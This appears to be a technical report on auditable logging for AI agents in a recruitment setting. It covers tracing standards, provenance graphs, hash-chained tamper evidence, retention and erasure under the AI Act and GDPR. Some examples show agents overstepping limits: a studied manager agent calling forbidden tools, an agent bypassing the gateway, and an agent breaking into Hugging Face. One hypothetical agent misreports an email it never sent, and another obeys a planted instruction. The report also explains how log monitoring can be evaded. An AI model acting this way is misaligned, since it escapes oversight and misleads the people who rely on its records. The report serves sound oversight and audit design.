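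Solozobov proposes adding linked records from every agent, a way to assemble them and detect gaps, and a record of which agent had authority for each part of the result. These additions would make four of the six properties partly available, but logic and boundary would remain unavailable. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a similar design, in which each event identifies its parent event and later records refer to the exact evidence behind a decision. Both approaches depend on cooperation, because V can make its own agents produce such records but cannot force M to reveal how its model reached an answer.

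Linked records can be consistent with each other and still be wrong if they repeat an early extraction error, such as A-1042's missed payroll job. Solozobov calls this spreading error a "cascade of uncertainty". It is particularly hard to detect in hiring, because E never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. To find such an error, V or E would have to reread a sample of rejected CVs and compare them with the figures the agent extracted.

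## Linking records to business processes

An agent's audit records can link to one another correctly and still not show which business matter the agent was working on. Suppose V's agent opens A-1042's CV at 14:10 on 14 February 2028, and the audit record has the right agent, credential, principal and file. A-1042 has applied for vacancy R-81, and at noon that day she complained about her rejection for vacancy R-77. The agent might have opened the CV for either vacancy or for the complaint. E needs to know which, because the GDPR lets A-1042 ask for the purpose of each look-up.

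Payments can be just as unclear. If an agent pays a supplier €4,200 and the supplier has two open invoices for that amount, even a perfect record of the transfer does not show which invoice the agent settled.

### Session, trace, case and object

Four kinds of identifier can appear in the same record, and each covers a different stretch of work.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One conversation between a user and an agent | CONV-204 |
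| Technical trace | The chain of calls between programs that one request sets off | A random 32-character value |
| Process case | One run of a business process | APP-5521, A-1042's application for R-77 |
| Business object | A person, document or other thing the process uses or changes | A-1042; R-77; CV version 2 |

A session is a poor substitute for a case. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner et al., 2026) treats each conversation as one case, but acknowledges that this fails if the user changes the subject. If E's recruiter asks the agent to screen applicants for R-77 and then, in the same chat, to arrange interviews for R-81, one session covers two vacancies. An application can also outlast a session by weeks. APP-5521 might involve a screening in February, a complaint in March and dozens of technical traces.

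### How a trace identifier travels

Programs can pass a trace identifier to each other in a standard format, which W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines for web requests. W3C is the main standards body for the web. The calling program adds a header named `traceparent`, such as:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The header opens with the format version, `00`. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the chain. The 16 after that identify the caller's operation, and the final `01` means that the caller may have recorded the request.

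When V's software asks the email service to write to A-1042, the service keeps the trace identifier but puts its own operation's identifier in the third part of the header before it calls anything else. An investigator can then work out which call led to which. If the header is missing, the receiving program creates a new trace identifier, which splits the chain in two with no error message in either half.

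Trace Context has two limits that matter for audit. Many companies record only a sample of traces to save money, and other programs can ignore the last part of the header, which is only a recommendation. If V recorded one trace in 100, it would have about one trace for the 120 applicants of R-77. V should therefore write its audit records separately and in full, and use the trace identifier only to connect those records.

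W3C also forbids personal data in the header and in its companion, `tracestate`, which holds product-specific tracing information. E can connect the case identifier, APP-5521, to a named person, so V must send it outside both headers.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common way to produce traces and logs. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names so that different tools can read the same data. Each timed step of a trace, such as a model call or a tool call, is called a "span".

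The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field | Content | Value for R-77 |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Type of operation | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent | V's recruiting agent |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | Its version | 5.8.2 |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session | CONV-204 |
| `gen_ai.workflow.name` | The kind of workflow | `screen_applicants` |

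The last two fields come closest to a case identifier, but the conversation may cover several vacancies, and the workflow name is the same for every vacancy. V would have to add its own field for APP-5521.

The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026, where their status was "Development", and that they had no official release by 21 August. V can use the names now but should record which version of the conventions it follows.

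Products that advertise support for OpenTelemetry may not produce compatible data. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compares more than a dozen libraries. Some replace the standard field names with their own, and one stores every number as text. A wrong name typically produces a zero on a dashboard and no error, and one non-compliant layer can break the whole chain. Groves works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but the advice to inspect the raw output takes little effort to follow. V could send a made-up application through the whole process and check that every record contains the application's identifier.

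### Passing the case identifier into every tool call

E's workflow system tracks the stage of each application. When applicant A-1042 applies, the system creates the identifier APP-5521, and it passes this identifier to V's software when it starts the agent. V's software adds the identifier to every tool call and audit record. If a call concerns several applications, the software adds a list of their identifiers.

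The model should not supply the identifier. It might copy a digit wrongly, or follow a planted instruction to use someone else's number.

Suppose the email service drops the case identifier because it has no field for it. On 14 February the agent sends A-1042 a rejection for R-77 and an interview invitation for R-81, and an hour later the service reports that one email to her address bounced. E cannot tell whether she missed the rejection or the invitation. Matching by time won't help much, because the service may have queued either message. A search for APP-5521 also returns no delivery record, so E appears never to have told her the result of that application.

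V can fix this without changing the email service. Most email services return a message number, which V's gateway can store next to APP-5521. The bounce report will contain the same number, so V can trace the bounce back to the case.

Even a single company's agents may lack a shared identifier. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log. Following one request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. The paper notes that passing the trace context between the agents would make it possible to follow a request directly.

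### One run and 120 applicants

Process mining methods use an event log to reconstruct how a process ran. An analyst can use them to map the steps, find unusual routes and compare each case with the designed process. Each event in the log needs a case, an activity and a time, for example "APP-5521, propose rejection, 10:12:41". The traditional log format is XES (eXtensible Event Stream).

This works well when every event belongs to one case, but an agent that handles applicants together can produce events that belong to several. Suppose one run for R-77 produces 122 events: one for loading the criteria, 120 for scoring individual CVs and one for ranking all 120 applications. E has to choose what counts as a case.

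| Log design | Size | Events found for A-1042 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application is the case; copy shared events | 360 rows | 3 | Loading and ranking each appear 120 times |
| Application is the case; omit shared events | 120 rows | 1 | Her case has no criteria and no ranking |
| Vacancy is the case | 122 rows | No separate history | All applicants form one sequence |
| Object-centric log | 122 events and 482 links | 3 | Queries are more complicated |

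Copying the shared events distorts every total. If the ranking call cost €0.60, adding up the copied rows would give €72. Omitting the events avoids this inflation but also leaves out the comparison that may have decided A-1042's result.

Treating the vacancy as the case can hide a serious fault. The sequence "approve, reject, approve, reject" looks correct in the log, but the second approval might be for rejecting applicant A-1043, while the second rejection went to A-1042, whose rejection nobody had approved.

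An object-centric log avoids this choice because one event can relate to several objects. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren et al., 2024) defines a format for such logs. The ranking remains a single event, with links to R-77 and to all 120 applications. The 482 links in the table consist of 121 for loading the criteria, 121 for the ranking, and two for each of the 120 scores.

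V can also label each link with the object's role, such as "vacancy" for R-77 and "ranked application" for APP-5521. The format also records relations between objects, such as A-1042 submitting APP-5521, and changes to objects. V can store the log as a database file, XML or JSON.

If E wants to check that the agent loaded the criteria before it scored each application, the direct links from the loading of the criteria to the applications are worth keeping. V could save 120 links by linking the loading only to R-77, since each application already has a link to the vacancy. But *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024) reports that analysts mostly use links between objects for filtering and searching, and links from events to objects for mapping processes and checking compliance.

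Vu and colleagues chose XES because existing process mining tools can read it, whereas newer models may need new algorithms. V could keep an object-centric log and export an XES file for a particular question, with a warning that the shared events appear more than once in the export.

### What the agent derived from what

An event log gives the order of events, which can mislead readers about cause. If V's agent opened A-1041's CV just before it proposed rejecting A-1042, the log does not establish that the first CV affected the proposal. Provenance records add this information by linking each result to the data and steps that produced it.

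The usual standard is W3C PROV. Its three basic classes are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents (people, organisations or programs responsible for activities). E's recruiter is therefore also an "agent" in PROV, so V should label software agents separately.

For A-1042, the chain would run backwards like this:

1. The assessment step generated the rejection proposal.
2. That step used the finding "26 months of payroll experience".
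3. The extraction step generated the finding.
4. The extraction step used version 2 of her CV.

V can also follow the same links forwards. If it discovers that its extraction step ignores the second page of a CV, it can find every proposal that used a finding from that step, without rereading the log of every run.

Standard PROV has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds classes for AI agents, their tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Its demonstration uses a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. After each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, and an AI agent selects one of the settings. Because each choice affects the next, one mistake can spread through the whole object.

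The researchers show five searches, including ones that find the full origin of a decision, the prompt behind a surprising decision and the later steps that a faulty decision affected. The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the paper does not measure how often the searches find the true cause of an error. The paper does show that one graph can hold both agent steps and ordinary software steps, and V would need such a graph for recruitment.

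Existing logs may already contain some of these links in a less useful form. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that converts chronological agent logs into provenance graphs and lines up several runs for comparison. V could use such a tool to see where two runs on the same CV began to differ.

PROV cannot express some relations that matter in a dispute. If the university's reply contradicts A-1042's CV, a PROV record can show that the agent used both documents but not that they disagree. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, identifies "support" and "contradict" as new relations because they depend on comparing content. A program that adds them has to judge that content and may be wrong.

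### Links to owners, controls and registers

V and E can also link each record to the documents that govern the process.

| Link | Example | Question it helps to answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process step | HIRE-5, "decide on application", version 2 | What was the agent supposed to be doing? | Good practice |
| Process owner | HR-03, E's head of recruitment | Who can change the process? | Good practice |
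| SOC 2 control | AC-07, V's approval step | Which control does this record help to test? | Inferred from how auditors test controls |
| GDPR register | Entry 7, version 3 | For what purpose did E use the data? | Article 30 requires the entry, not the link |
| AI Act registration | V's entry for the agent in the EU database | Which registered system acted? | The Act requires V to register the system, not to add the link |

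The control link should point to V's own control, not just to a criterion such as CC6.3, because several controls may serve one criterion. The auditor can use the link to find evidence for a sampled change, but not to build the population of changes to sample from, because that population would omit any change that bypassed the control.

V's records need to contain only the process step and its version if a separate table lists the owner, control, register entry and registration for that step. E would maintain its owners and register entries in the table, and V would maintain its controls and registration. The table needs start and end dates so that a record from February still leads to whoever owned the process in February.

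Ordinary code should assign the step, based on the tool and the stage of the application. If no step fits, the field should contain "unplanned". Assigning the nearest step would make the log look tidier but hide the actions E most needs to examine.

### Finding everything done to A-1042

With these links in place, one database query can return A-1042's history. The table names below are simplified.

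```sql
WITH hers AS (
  SELECT 'A-1042' AS object_id
  UNION
  SELECT target_id
  FROM object_link
  WHERE source_id = 'A-1042'
    AND relation IN ('submitted', 'received', 'subject_of')
)
SELECT DISTINCT e.event_id, e.time, e.activity,
       e.actor, s.register_entry
FROM event e
JOIN event_object eo ON eo.event_id = e.event_id
JOIN hers h ON h.object_id = eo.object_id
LEFT JOIN process_step s
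  ON s.step_id = e.step_id
  AND s.version = e.step_version
ORDER BY e.time;
```

The first part collects A-1042 and the objects that belong to her, such as her applications, CV versions, emails and complaints. The second part finds every event with a link to any of them. For the morning of 14 February, the result might be:

| Time | Event | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | Load criteria for 120 applications | Recruiting agent |
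| 09:47:12 | Score CV | Recruiting agent |
| 10:06:03 | Ask university to confirm degree | Background-check agent |
| 10:12:30 | Rank 120 applications | Recruiting agent |
| 10:12:41 | Propose rejection | Recruiting agent |
| 10:31:48 | Approve rejection | Recruiter REC-14 |
| 10:32:05 | Change status | Recruiting agent |
| 10:32:07 | Send rejection email | Recruiting agent |

The query does not follow the link from her application to R-77, because that would return every event for the other 119 applicants. It uses a `LEFT JOIN` to keep unplanned events, which have no matching process step and which an inner join would drop without warning.

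If E sends the result to A-1042, it must not disclose the identities or scores of the 119 other people linked to the ranking event.

The query finds only events that V or E linked to her. It would miss a colleague's access to her file if the colleague opened it directly in E's database, unless E imports that database's access log. E could look for other gaps by running the auditor's completeness test, starting from changes in E's database.

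### What studies of agent logs have found

Researchers have begun to apply process mining to agents, mostly in small experiments. The results suggest that an agent can reach an acceptable outcome through steps its designers did not intend.

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran the calculation 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 through a three-agent calculator 290 times. They told a manager agent to delegate the arithmetic and gave it no calculation tools, but in most runs it called the tools anyway. The calculator agent sometimes called a tool for evaluating parentheses because the model had added parentheses to the expression, which originally had none.

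Giving the manager an empty list of tools did not fully stop the calls, but stricter wording in its instructions did, at least in that test. For V, a gateway that refused the calls would be safer than either fix.

The researchers at IBM also calculated how many runs an analyst needs to see a rare route. The arithmetic is the same as for the auditor's sample of 25 database changes. An analyst needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a route that occurs in 1% of runs. If V tested its agent on only the 120 applications for R-77, it would have about a 30% chance of missing such a route.

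Vu and colleagues at the software company SAP built four agents that run an imaginary coffee shop. Eighteen practitioners used the agents for an hour, producing 371 cases that included deliberate failures. The researchers compared the logs with the designed process and found that the order agent sometimes skipped calculating the total, and the barista agent sometimes skipped estimating the preparation time. For similar orders, 13 cases included the estimate and four did not, but all 17 ended with a completed order.

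After exploring the dashboards, 78% of the practitioners named the different process routes among the most valuable information, compared with 44% for compliance, and 83% reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. These figures measure opinion, and nobody tested whether the participants made better decisions with the dashboards. The failures came from a workshop, so the study cannot show how often agents skip steps in real companies.

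Other work assesses the correctness of an agent's result and process separately. *CXBench* (2026) tests customer-service agents and gives each run two verdicts. In a banking example, an agent may file the right dispute with the right details but omit a disclosure that the bank must make first. The outcome check would pass because it examines only the filed dispute. In a similar example from *AgentLTL* (2026), two runs produce the same answer, but only one of them searched the documents that support it.

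A compliance score can mislead if it counts every step equally. *One Step at a Time* (2026) uses OpenTelemetry traces to measure process adherence, and counts a run as adherent if the agent called at least half the expected tools. This threshold may be reasonable for comparing models, but for R-77, an agent could call four of the five expected tools, skip the request for approval and still pass.

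Process mining also cannot determine which route is right. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) reconstructs the workflow of an access-control agent from its logs and groups the agent's answers. The largest group had 58 answers that allowed access under a certain rule, and the next largest had 37 refusals. The example had no reference answers, so a person had to decide which group was desirable.

### When an agent leaves the designed process

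A fixed sequence is a poor test for an agent meant to choose its own steps. Suppose V's agent notices that A-1042's certificate is in German and translates it before the degree check. E's process map has no translation step, so a strict comparison would report a violation even though the extra step may have helped her.

*Agentic Business Process Management*, a research manifesto from 2026, proposes "framed autonomy", in which agents choose their actions within explicit limits. The manifesto sets out a research programme and does not show that the approach works in practice. For R-77, the limits could be rules about events:

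- no status change without an earlier approval for the same application
- no email before the status change
- no tool outside the approved list

The translation would satisfy all three rules if the translation tool were on the list. A rejection without approval would break the first rule, even if the rest of the run looked sensible. The rule must refer to the same application, which is another reason to put the case identifier in every record.

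E still has to review the steps that no rule covers. If translations appear in 30 of 120 applications, E might add them to the designed process and check whether its GDPR register covers the new recipient. If the agent searches for applicants' social media accounts in two cases, E should find out why before treating them as harmless variation.

### Links that make people easier to profile

The query used to answer A-1042's complaint could also return every job she has applied for at E, every score and every disagreement with a recruiter. If E showed this history to the next recruiter, an old rejection could count against her when she applied for a job to which it was irrelevant. E would then be using the links for a new purpose, which it would have to justify separately under the GDPR.

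V can limit this by making APP-5521 the normal search key, so that a recruiter sees one application at a time. Searching all of a person's applications could require a separate permission, which E would give to staff who handle access requests and complaints. E cannot remove the link between a person's applications, because it needs that link to give A-1042 a complete answer.

Outside services can build profiles too. W3C warns that a service could connect several requests from one transaction and draw conclusions about the person behind them, though it describes the risk as "theoretical rather than practical". A permanent identifier creates a greater risk than a random trace number. If V sent "A-1042" with every degree check, the company doing the checks could learn that the same person had applied to E three times in a year.

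V could instead send a new random reference with each check and keep the matching list itself. It could also start a new trace whenever a request leaves its systems. W3C allows this but advises companies to do it sparingly because it breaks the trace for other tracing tools. V would need to record the old and new trace identifiers together so that its own investigators could still connect them.

*From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) points to federated process mining, which may let companies study a shared process without pooling their raw event logs. E and a checking company could use it to find out how often degree checks delay a decision, but they would still need a shared reference to investigate the check on A-1042.

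## Protecting, keeping and erasing records

A-1042's history is good evidence only if the records behind it are unaltered and still exist when someone asks for them. Vendor V must therefore protect its agent's records against changes, including changes by its own staff. V and employer E must also delete personal data they no longer have a reason to keep, which is difficult if every alteration to the log looks like tampering.

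### Whether the rules require tamper evidence

A log is tamper-evident if someone can detect changes to it. Vendors often link this property to Article 12 of the AI Act. Containment AI (2026), for example, presents an immutable audit trail as important for complying with the article. Sharif's draft logging format states that hash chaining ensures that records "allow the tracing back of the AI system's operation". The draft puts these words in quotation marks under the heading of Article 12, but the article does not contain them.

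The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) does not mention tampering, integrity or hashes. OriginStamp, which sells proof of log integrity and would benefit from a stricter rule, concedes that the Act "does not mandate tamper-proof logging".

| Text | Wording on integrity | What follows for V |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | None | Protection is an inference, since V and authorities cannot rely on a log that anyone can edit unnoticed |
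| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | The organisation "shall" identify its requirements for integrity and confidentiality | V must decide how much protection it needs; checking for tampering is only something that logging "can" include |
| CEN's draft | Defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and has a clause on log protection | A missing entry is an integrity problem, just as an altered one is |
| SOC 2 criteria | No prescribed technology | If V promises customers tamper-evident logs, the auditor can test that promise |
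| GDPR, Article 32 | Security appropriate to the risk, including the integrity of processing systems | V and E must protect logs that contain personal data, but can choose the method |

ETSI's *Require tamper-evident audit logs for administrative actions affecting managed assets*, a proposal for another European standard, would explicitly require products to generate tamper-evident logs with "an integrity mechanism (e.g., hash-chain or equivalent)". It concerns administrators' actions, not those of AI agents.

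Tamper evidence for V's agent is therefore good practice under all three sets of rules. It could become a contractual duty if V seeks certification under AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents. The developer Brian Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*).

### A three-record hash chain

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Sharif's draft computes that value as follows:

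prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a standard way of writing out a record so that the same fields always produce the same bytes. SHA-256 turns those bytes into a hash, and "hex" means the hash is written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its field for the previous record's hash is empty.

The example below replaces SHA-256 with a toy hash that a reader can check on a calculator. It adds the time, the actor's number and the previous hash, squares the sum, and takes the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The agent is copy SA-3108 and the recruiter is REC-14.

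| Record | Event | Time | Actor | Previous hash | Sum | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose rejection | 101241 | 3108 | 0 | 104,349 | 2914 |
| 2 | Approve rejection | 103148 | 14 | 2914 | 106,076 | 742 |
| 3 | Change status | 103205 | 3108 | 742 | 107,055 | 885 |

Suppose an engineer at V discovers that REC-14 had not finished her training. To hide this, he changes the actor in record 2 to REC-19, who had finished hers. This changes the sum to 106,081 and the hash to 4389. Record 3 still contains the original hash, 742, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch between records 2 and 3.

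The mismatch does not show who made the change or what the record contained before. V would need a backup to restore the original.

The toy hash has only 9,973 possible results, so the engineer could easily find a false record that also gives 742. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that give the same result.

### What a hash chain misses

A chain can't reveal entries that were never created. If V's agent bypasses the gateway and changes an applicant's status without creating an entry, the chain remains intact. V would have to find the omission by comparing the log with E's database.

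The end of the chain is also unprotected. If the engineer deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still match. He could also edit record 3 undetected, because no later record contains its hash yet.

Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it. After changing record 2, the engineer could replace 742 with 4389 in record 3, which gives record 3 a new hash of 701. Every link would then be correct. Zorz describes the same weakness in Kuan's open-source tool halo-record, where an operator could delete an embarrassing day's records and re-seal the chain.

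In Sharif's draft, each session has its own chain, so deleting a whole session leaves every other chain intact, unless another record refers to the missing session. To detect the loss, V would need a list of sessions stored elsewhere.

A chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the agent reports that it sent an email when it did not, the chain shows only that nobody has changed the report since.

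### Outside witnesses, signatures and timestamps

An outside witness can reveal whether someone has deleted records or rewritten the chain. Zorz explains that the witness periodically stores the number of records and the hash of the latest one. In the example, it would store "3 records, 885". If the engineer deleted record 3, the count would fall to two, and if he rewrote the chain, the final hash would be 701 instead of 885.

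Kuan plans to fund his work by selling a witness service, but V could start by sending the two numbers to E every hour. E would have little reason to help V hide a mistake. V could still rewrite anything it had recorded since the last report, so the interval should be short. If A-1042 suspected V and E of acting together, a witness independent of both would be more convincing.

Digital signatures make it harder to forge individual records. V's software signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An engineer who could edit the database but not use the private key could not produce a valid signature for REC-19's supposed approval. If he could use the key, he could sign the whole rewritten chain, so V should keep the key in a separate service that log administrators cannot control. Signatures do not reveal that the final record was deleted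 either.

An outside timestamp prevents backdating. V sends a hash of the record to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a particular time. If the engineer rewrote February's log in April, he could not get a February timestamp for the new version. The authority never sees the record and cannot confirm that the recorded event took place.

### Separate storage and independent recording

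Sharif's draft recommends two copies of the log. One is a searchable database for daily work. The other is a store that accepts new records but does not allow changes, preferably controlled by someone other than the agent's operator. V would compare the copies every hour or day and investigate any difference.

Separate storage also helps when an attacker destroys evidence. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan's account in Zorz, investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. A hash chain would not have restored the missing logs.

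An agent that writes its own records can leave out an action or describe it wrongly. Sharif's draft lets agents write their own records if they have no verified identity or only a self-issued one. For agents whose identity an authority has confirmed, it recommends that an independent recorder, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key.

V already needs a gateway to block unauthorised tool calls, so the gateway can write the records too. The records are then independent of the agent but not of V, which runs both the agent and the gateway.

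*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence much as auditors do, with an agent's own explanation at the bottom, a company's internal records above it, and confirmation from an outside party at the top. In its hypothetical example, a trading agent has its holding as 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The survey covers trading, but its ranking also supports taking recorded results from E's database and the email service instead of from the agent.

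### Write-once storage

V can get much of this protection without building a hash chain. Many cloud storage services let a customer lock a file so that nobody can change or delete it for a fixed period. V's gateway could save its records in locked files every minute, in an account that the agent's engineers cannot manage.

The settings matter because some services offer a weaker lock that an administrator with special permission can remove. A lock protects only the records that reach the store, so V still has to check for missing ones.

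Write-once storage prevents changes, whereas a hash chain only detects them. However, write-once storage requires an outsider to trust the storage company and V's description of the settings. With a hash chain and an outside witness, E can check for changes itself. For a small vendor, write-once storage and a hash sent to customers at regular intervals would probably be enough, and individual signatures could wait until a customer needs them.

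The lock can also prevent lawful deletion. If V locked complete CVs for five years, it could not delete A-1042's CV even if she had a right to have it erased. V should store CVs elsewhere and lock only short records, for only as long as it is sure it must keep them.

### Measured costs

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built and tested PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions on a user's own computer. It uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain, hashing each record and then combining the hashes in pairs until one remains.

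A tree shortens the proof that a log contains a particular record. With 10,000 records, the proof needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. V could prove to E that the approval for A-1042 was in the log without revealing any other applicant's record.

| Measurement on a desktop computer | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to process and record an action | 0.7–1.3 milliseconds |
| Actions per second | About 390–450 |
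| Time to produce a proof from 10,000 records | About 19 milliseconds |

The 18,240 database changes in V's first quarter would take about 24 seconds at 1.3 milliseconds each. Larger logs may be a problem for this version, because it loads every hash before producing a proof. Zhang found a test with 100,000 records impractical but expects a better loading method to fix this.

Zhang also changed the third of five records directly in the database, and the check detected the change. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the whole tree, and suggests publishing the tree's top hash elsewhere.

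PunkGo also does not record actions that it refuses because they are outside the agent's permissions. In one test, five such attempts left no entries. V needs a record of these attempts to notice when an agent keeps trying to open the wrong files.

According to Sharif, hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, and getting an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. V can avoid most of the delay by requesting one timestamp for each batch. Storage also costs little, since Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day take up 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. For most companies, managing keys and investigating mismatches will probably cost more than the computing.

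### How long to keep records

The three sets of rules use different starting points, and only the AI Act gives fixed numbers.

| Source | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Appropriate to the intended purpose, and at least six months | Logs under the provider's or deployer's control |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Technical and quality documentation |
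| SOC 2 | No fixed period | Evidence from the examination period, until the auditor has finished |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | No longer than necessary for the purpose | Personal data that identify someone |
| French data protection authority (CNIL), 2021 recommendation | Usually six months to one year | Logs of access to personal data and changes to them |

Article 19 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires financial institutions to keep these logs with the documentation they must keep under financial services law. A bank that uses a high-risk agent to assess loan applicants may therefore have to keep its logs for much longer than V.

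Six months may be too short for SOC 2. If an examination covers all of 2028 and the auditor finishes in March 2029, V may need a record from January 2028 for almost 15 months. Sharif's draft recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, which would also be too short in this case. (It attributes the legal minimum of six months to Article 12(1), although the rule is in Articles 19 and 26(6).)

The CNIL's recommendation is not binding, but it gives E a useful benchmark. The CNIL accepts retention for more than one year, generally up to three, where a company can justify it, for example because it needs the logs to detect misuse by authorised staff. E should therefore have a particularly good reason for keeping logs longer than one year.

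VDE's summary of the draft ISO/IEC 24970 says companies should store logs long term only for legal or regulatory purposes, with secure backups and rules about who can read, write or delete them. CEN's draft could lengthen the retention period because it ties retention to the time needed to discover irreversible harm.

### A retention schedule for vacancy R-77

The schedule below starts with the rejection on 14 February 2028. It assumes that V's examination covers all of 2028 and that the auditor finishes on 31 March 2029. The periods are illustrative, and E would have to adjust them to national time limits for discrimination claims.

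| Material | Delete on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model-generated reasoning kept for debugging | 15 March 2028 | V needs it only to investigate recent faults |
| CV, findings on each criterion and full proposal | 14 February 2029 | E may have to explain the decision or compare outcomes across vacancies |
| Table that connects random references to applicants | 14 February 2029 | E no longer needs to find individual applicants |
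| Short records of tool calls, proposals and approvals | 31 March 2029 | AI Act minimum, then the auditor's tests |
| Prompts, tool lists and policies | Ten years after the agent goes on the market | V includes them in its technical documentation |
| Proof of each deletion, without applicants' data | Two years after the deletion | Auditors and authorities may ask whether E followed the schedule |

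V can delete the reasoning after 30 days only if the reasoning is separate from the logs that Article 12 requires. If V relies on the reasoning to comply with Article 12, the six-month minimum probably applies. V should decide whether the reasoning is part of the required logs when it designs the log, because a decision made after a complaint would be hard to defend.

The short records last about 13 and a half months, slightly longer than the CNIL's usual maximum. In their last six weeks, E can no longer look up the random references they contain, so the risk to applicants is small. They still contain the recruiter's code, and E should remove the link between that code and her name once it no longer needs to know who reviewed each case.

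A-1042's complaint changes the retention schedule for her own records. E should copy the relevant ones to a complaint file and keep them until the dispute is over and no further claim is likely. E has no reason to keep the other 119 applicants' full CVs that long, although it may need some comparative data if she alleges discrimination.

V may also have to delete records early. When a contract ends, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return personal data, unless EU or national law requires it to store the data. If E left V in April 2028, V could keep the logs covered by Article 19 of the AI Act until the six months were over. That exception would not cover copies of CVs outside those logs.

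### When A-1042 asks for erasure

Suppose A-1042 asks E on 1 June 2028 to erase everything it holds about her. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure in several situations, including when E no longer needs the data for their original purpose. Two of the exceptions in Article 17(3) matter here.

E can keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires E to keep the agent's logs until at least 14 August 2028, so E can refuse to erase those entries in June. E can also keep data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Her complaint about R-77 makes that need realistic, but the general possibility that an applicant might sue would not be enough.

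Both exceptions apply only as far as the data are necessary. For example, E would still have to erase an extra copy of her CV in a recruiter's folder or a profile it had kept for future vacancies without a valid reason.

The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where another law requires storage. Since each rule has an exception for the other, it is unclear which prevails. The more sensible reading is that a general request for erasure does not shorten the six months. Otherwise the minimum would have little effect for a recruiting agent, since almost all its logs concern identifiable people.

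SOC 2 is not a law, so it does not create a comparable exception. If A-1042 asked again in October, after the six months and with no dispute pending, V could not refuse merely because its auditor might select her record. V could give the auditor a version that doesn't identify her. E might argue that it still needed the data to show it had treated applicants fairly, but it would have to justify that purpose separately.

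### Whether a hash is personal data

V might erase A-1042's CV but keep its hash so the chain stays complete. Whether the GDPR still applies to the hash depends partly on who holds it and what else they know.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises *EDPS v SRB*, the leading case on coded data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced the commenters' names with random codes before sending comments to another organisation. Datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that only the SRB could connect the codes to names.

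The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, it matters whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer because it could identify them itself. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

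The court did not decide a case about hashes. Applied to V's log, its reasoning suggests these answers:

| Holder | What it has | Probably personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| E | Hash of the CV, applicant number and her name | Yes |
| V, after deleting the CV | Hash and applicant number, which E can still trace | Yes, if V can reasonably get the name from E |
| Time-stamping authority | One hash for a batch of 5,000 records | No, because it cannot reasonably identify anyone |

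Deleting the CV and the applicant number may not be enough either, because people can sometimes guess what a hash represents. Sharif's draft states that nobody can recover the original data from a content fingerprint. That is fair for long, unpredictable content but not for short entries. Suppose V hashes only an applicant number and one of four statuses. With 9,999 possible applicants, there are 39,996 combinations, and a computer could try them all in about 0.4 seconds at Sharif's figure of 0.01 milliseconds per hash.

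The hash of a long document can also reveal information to someone who has another copy. A-1042 may have sent the same CV file to employer F. If F obtained V's hash, it could hash its own copy, find a match and learn that she had applied to E.

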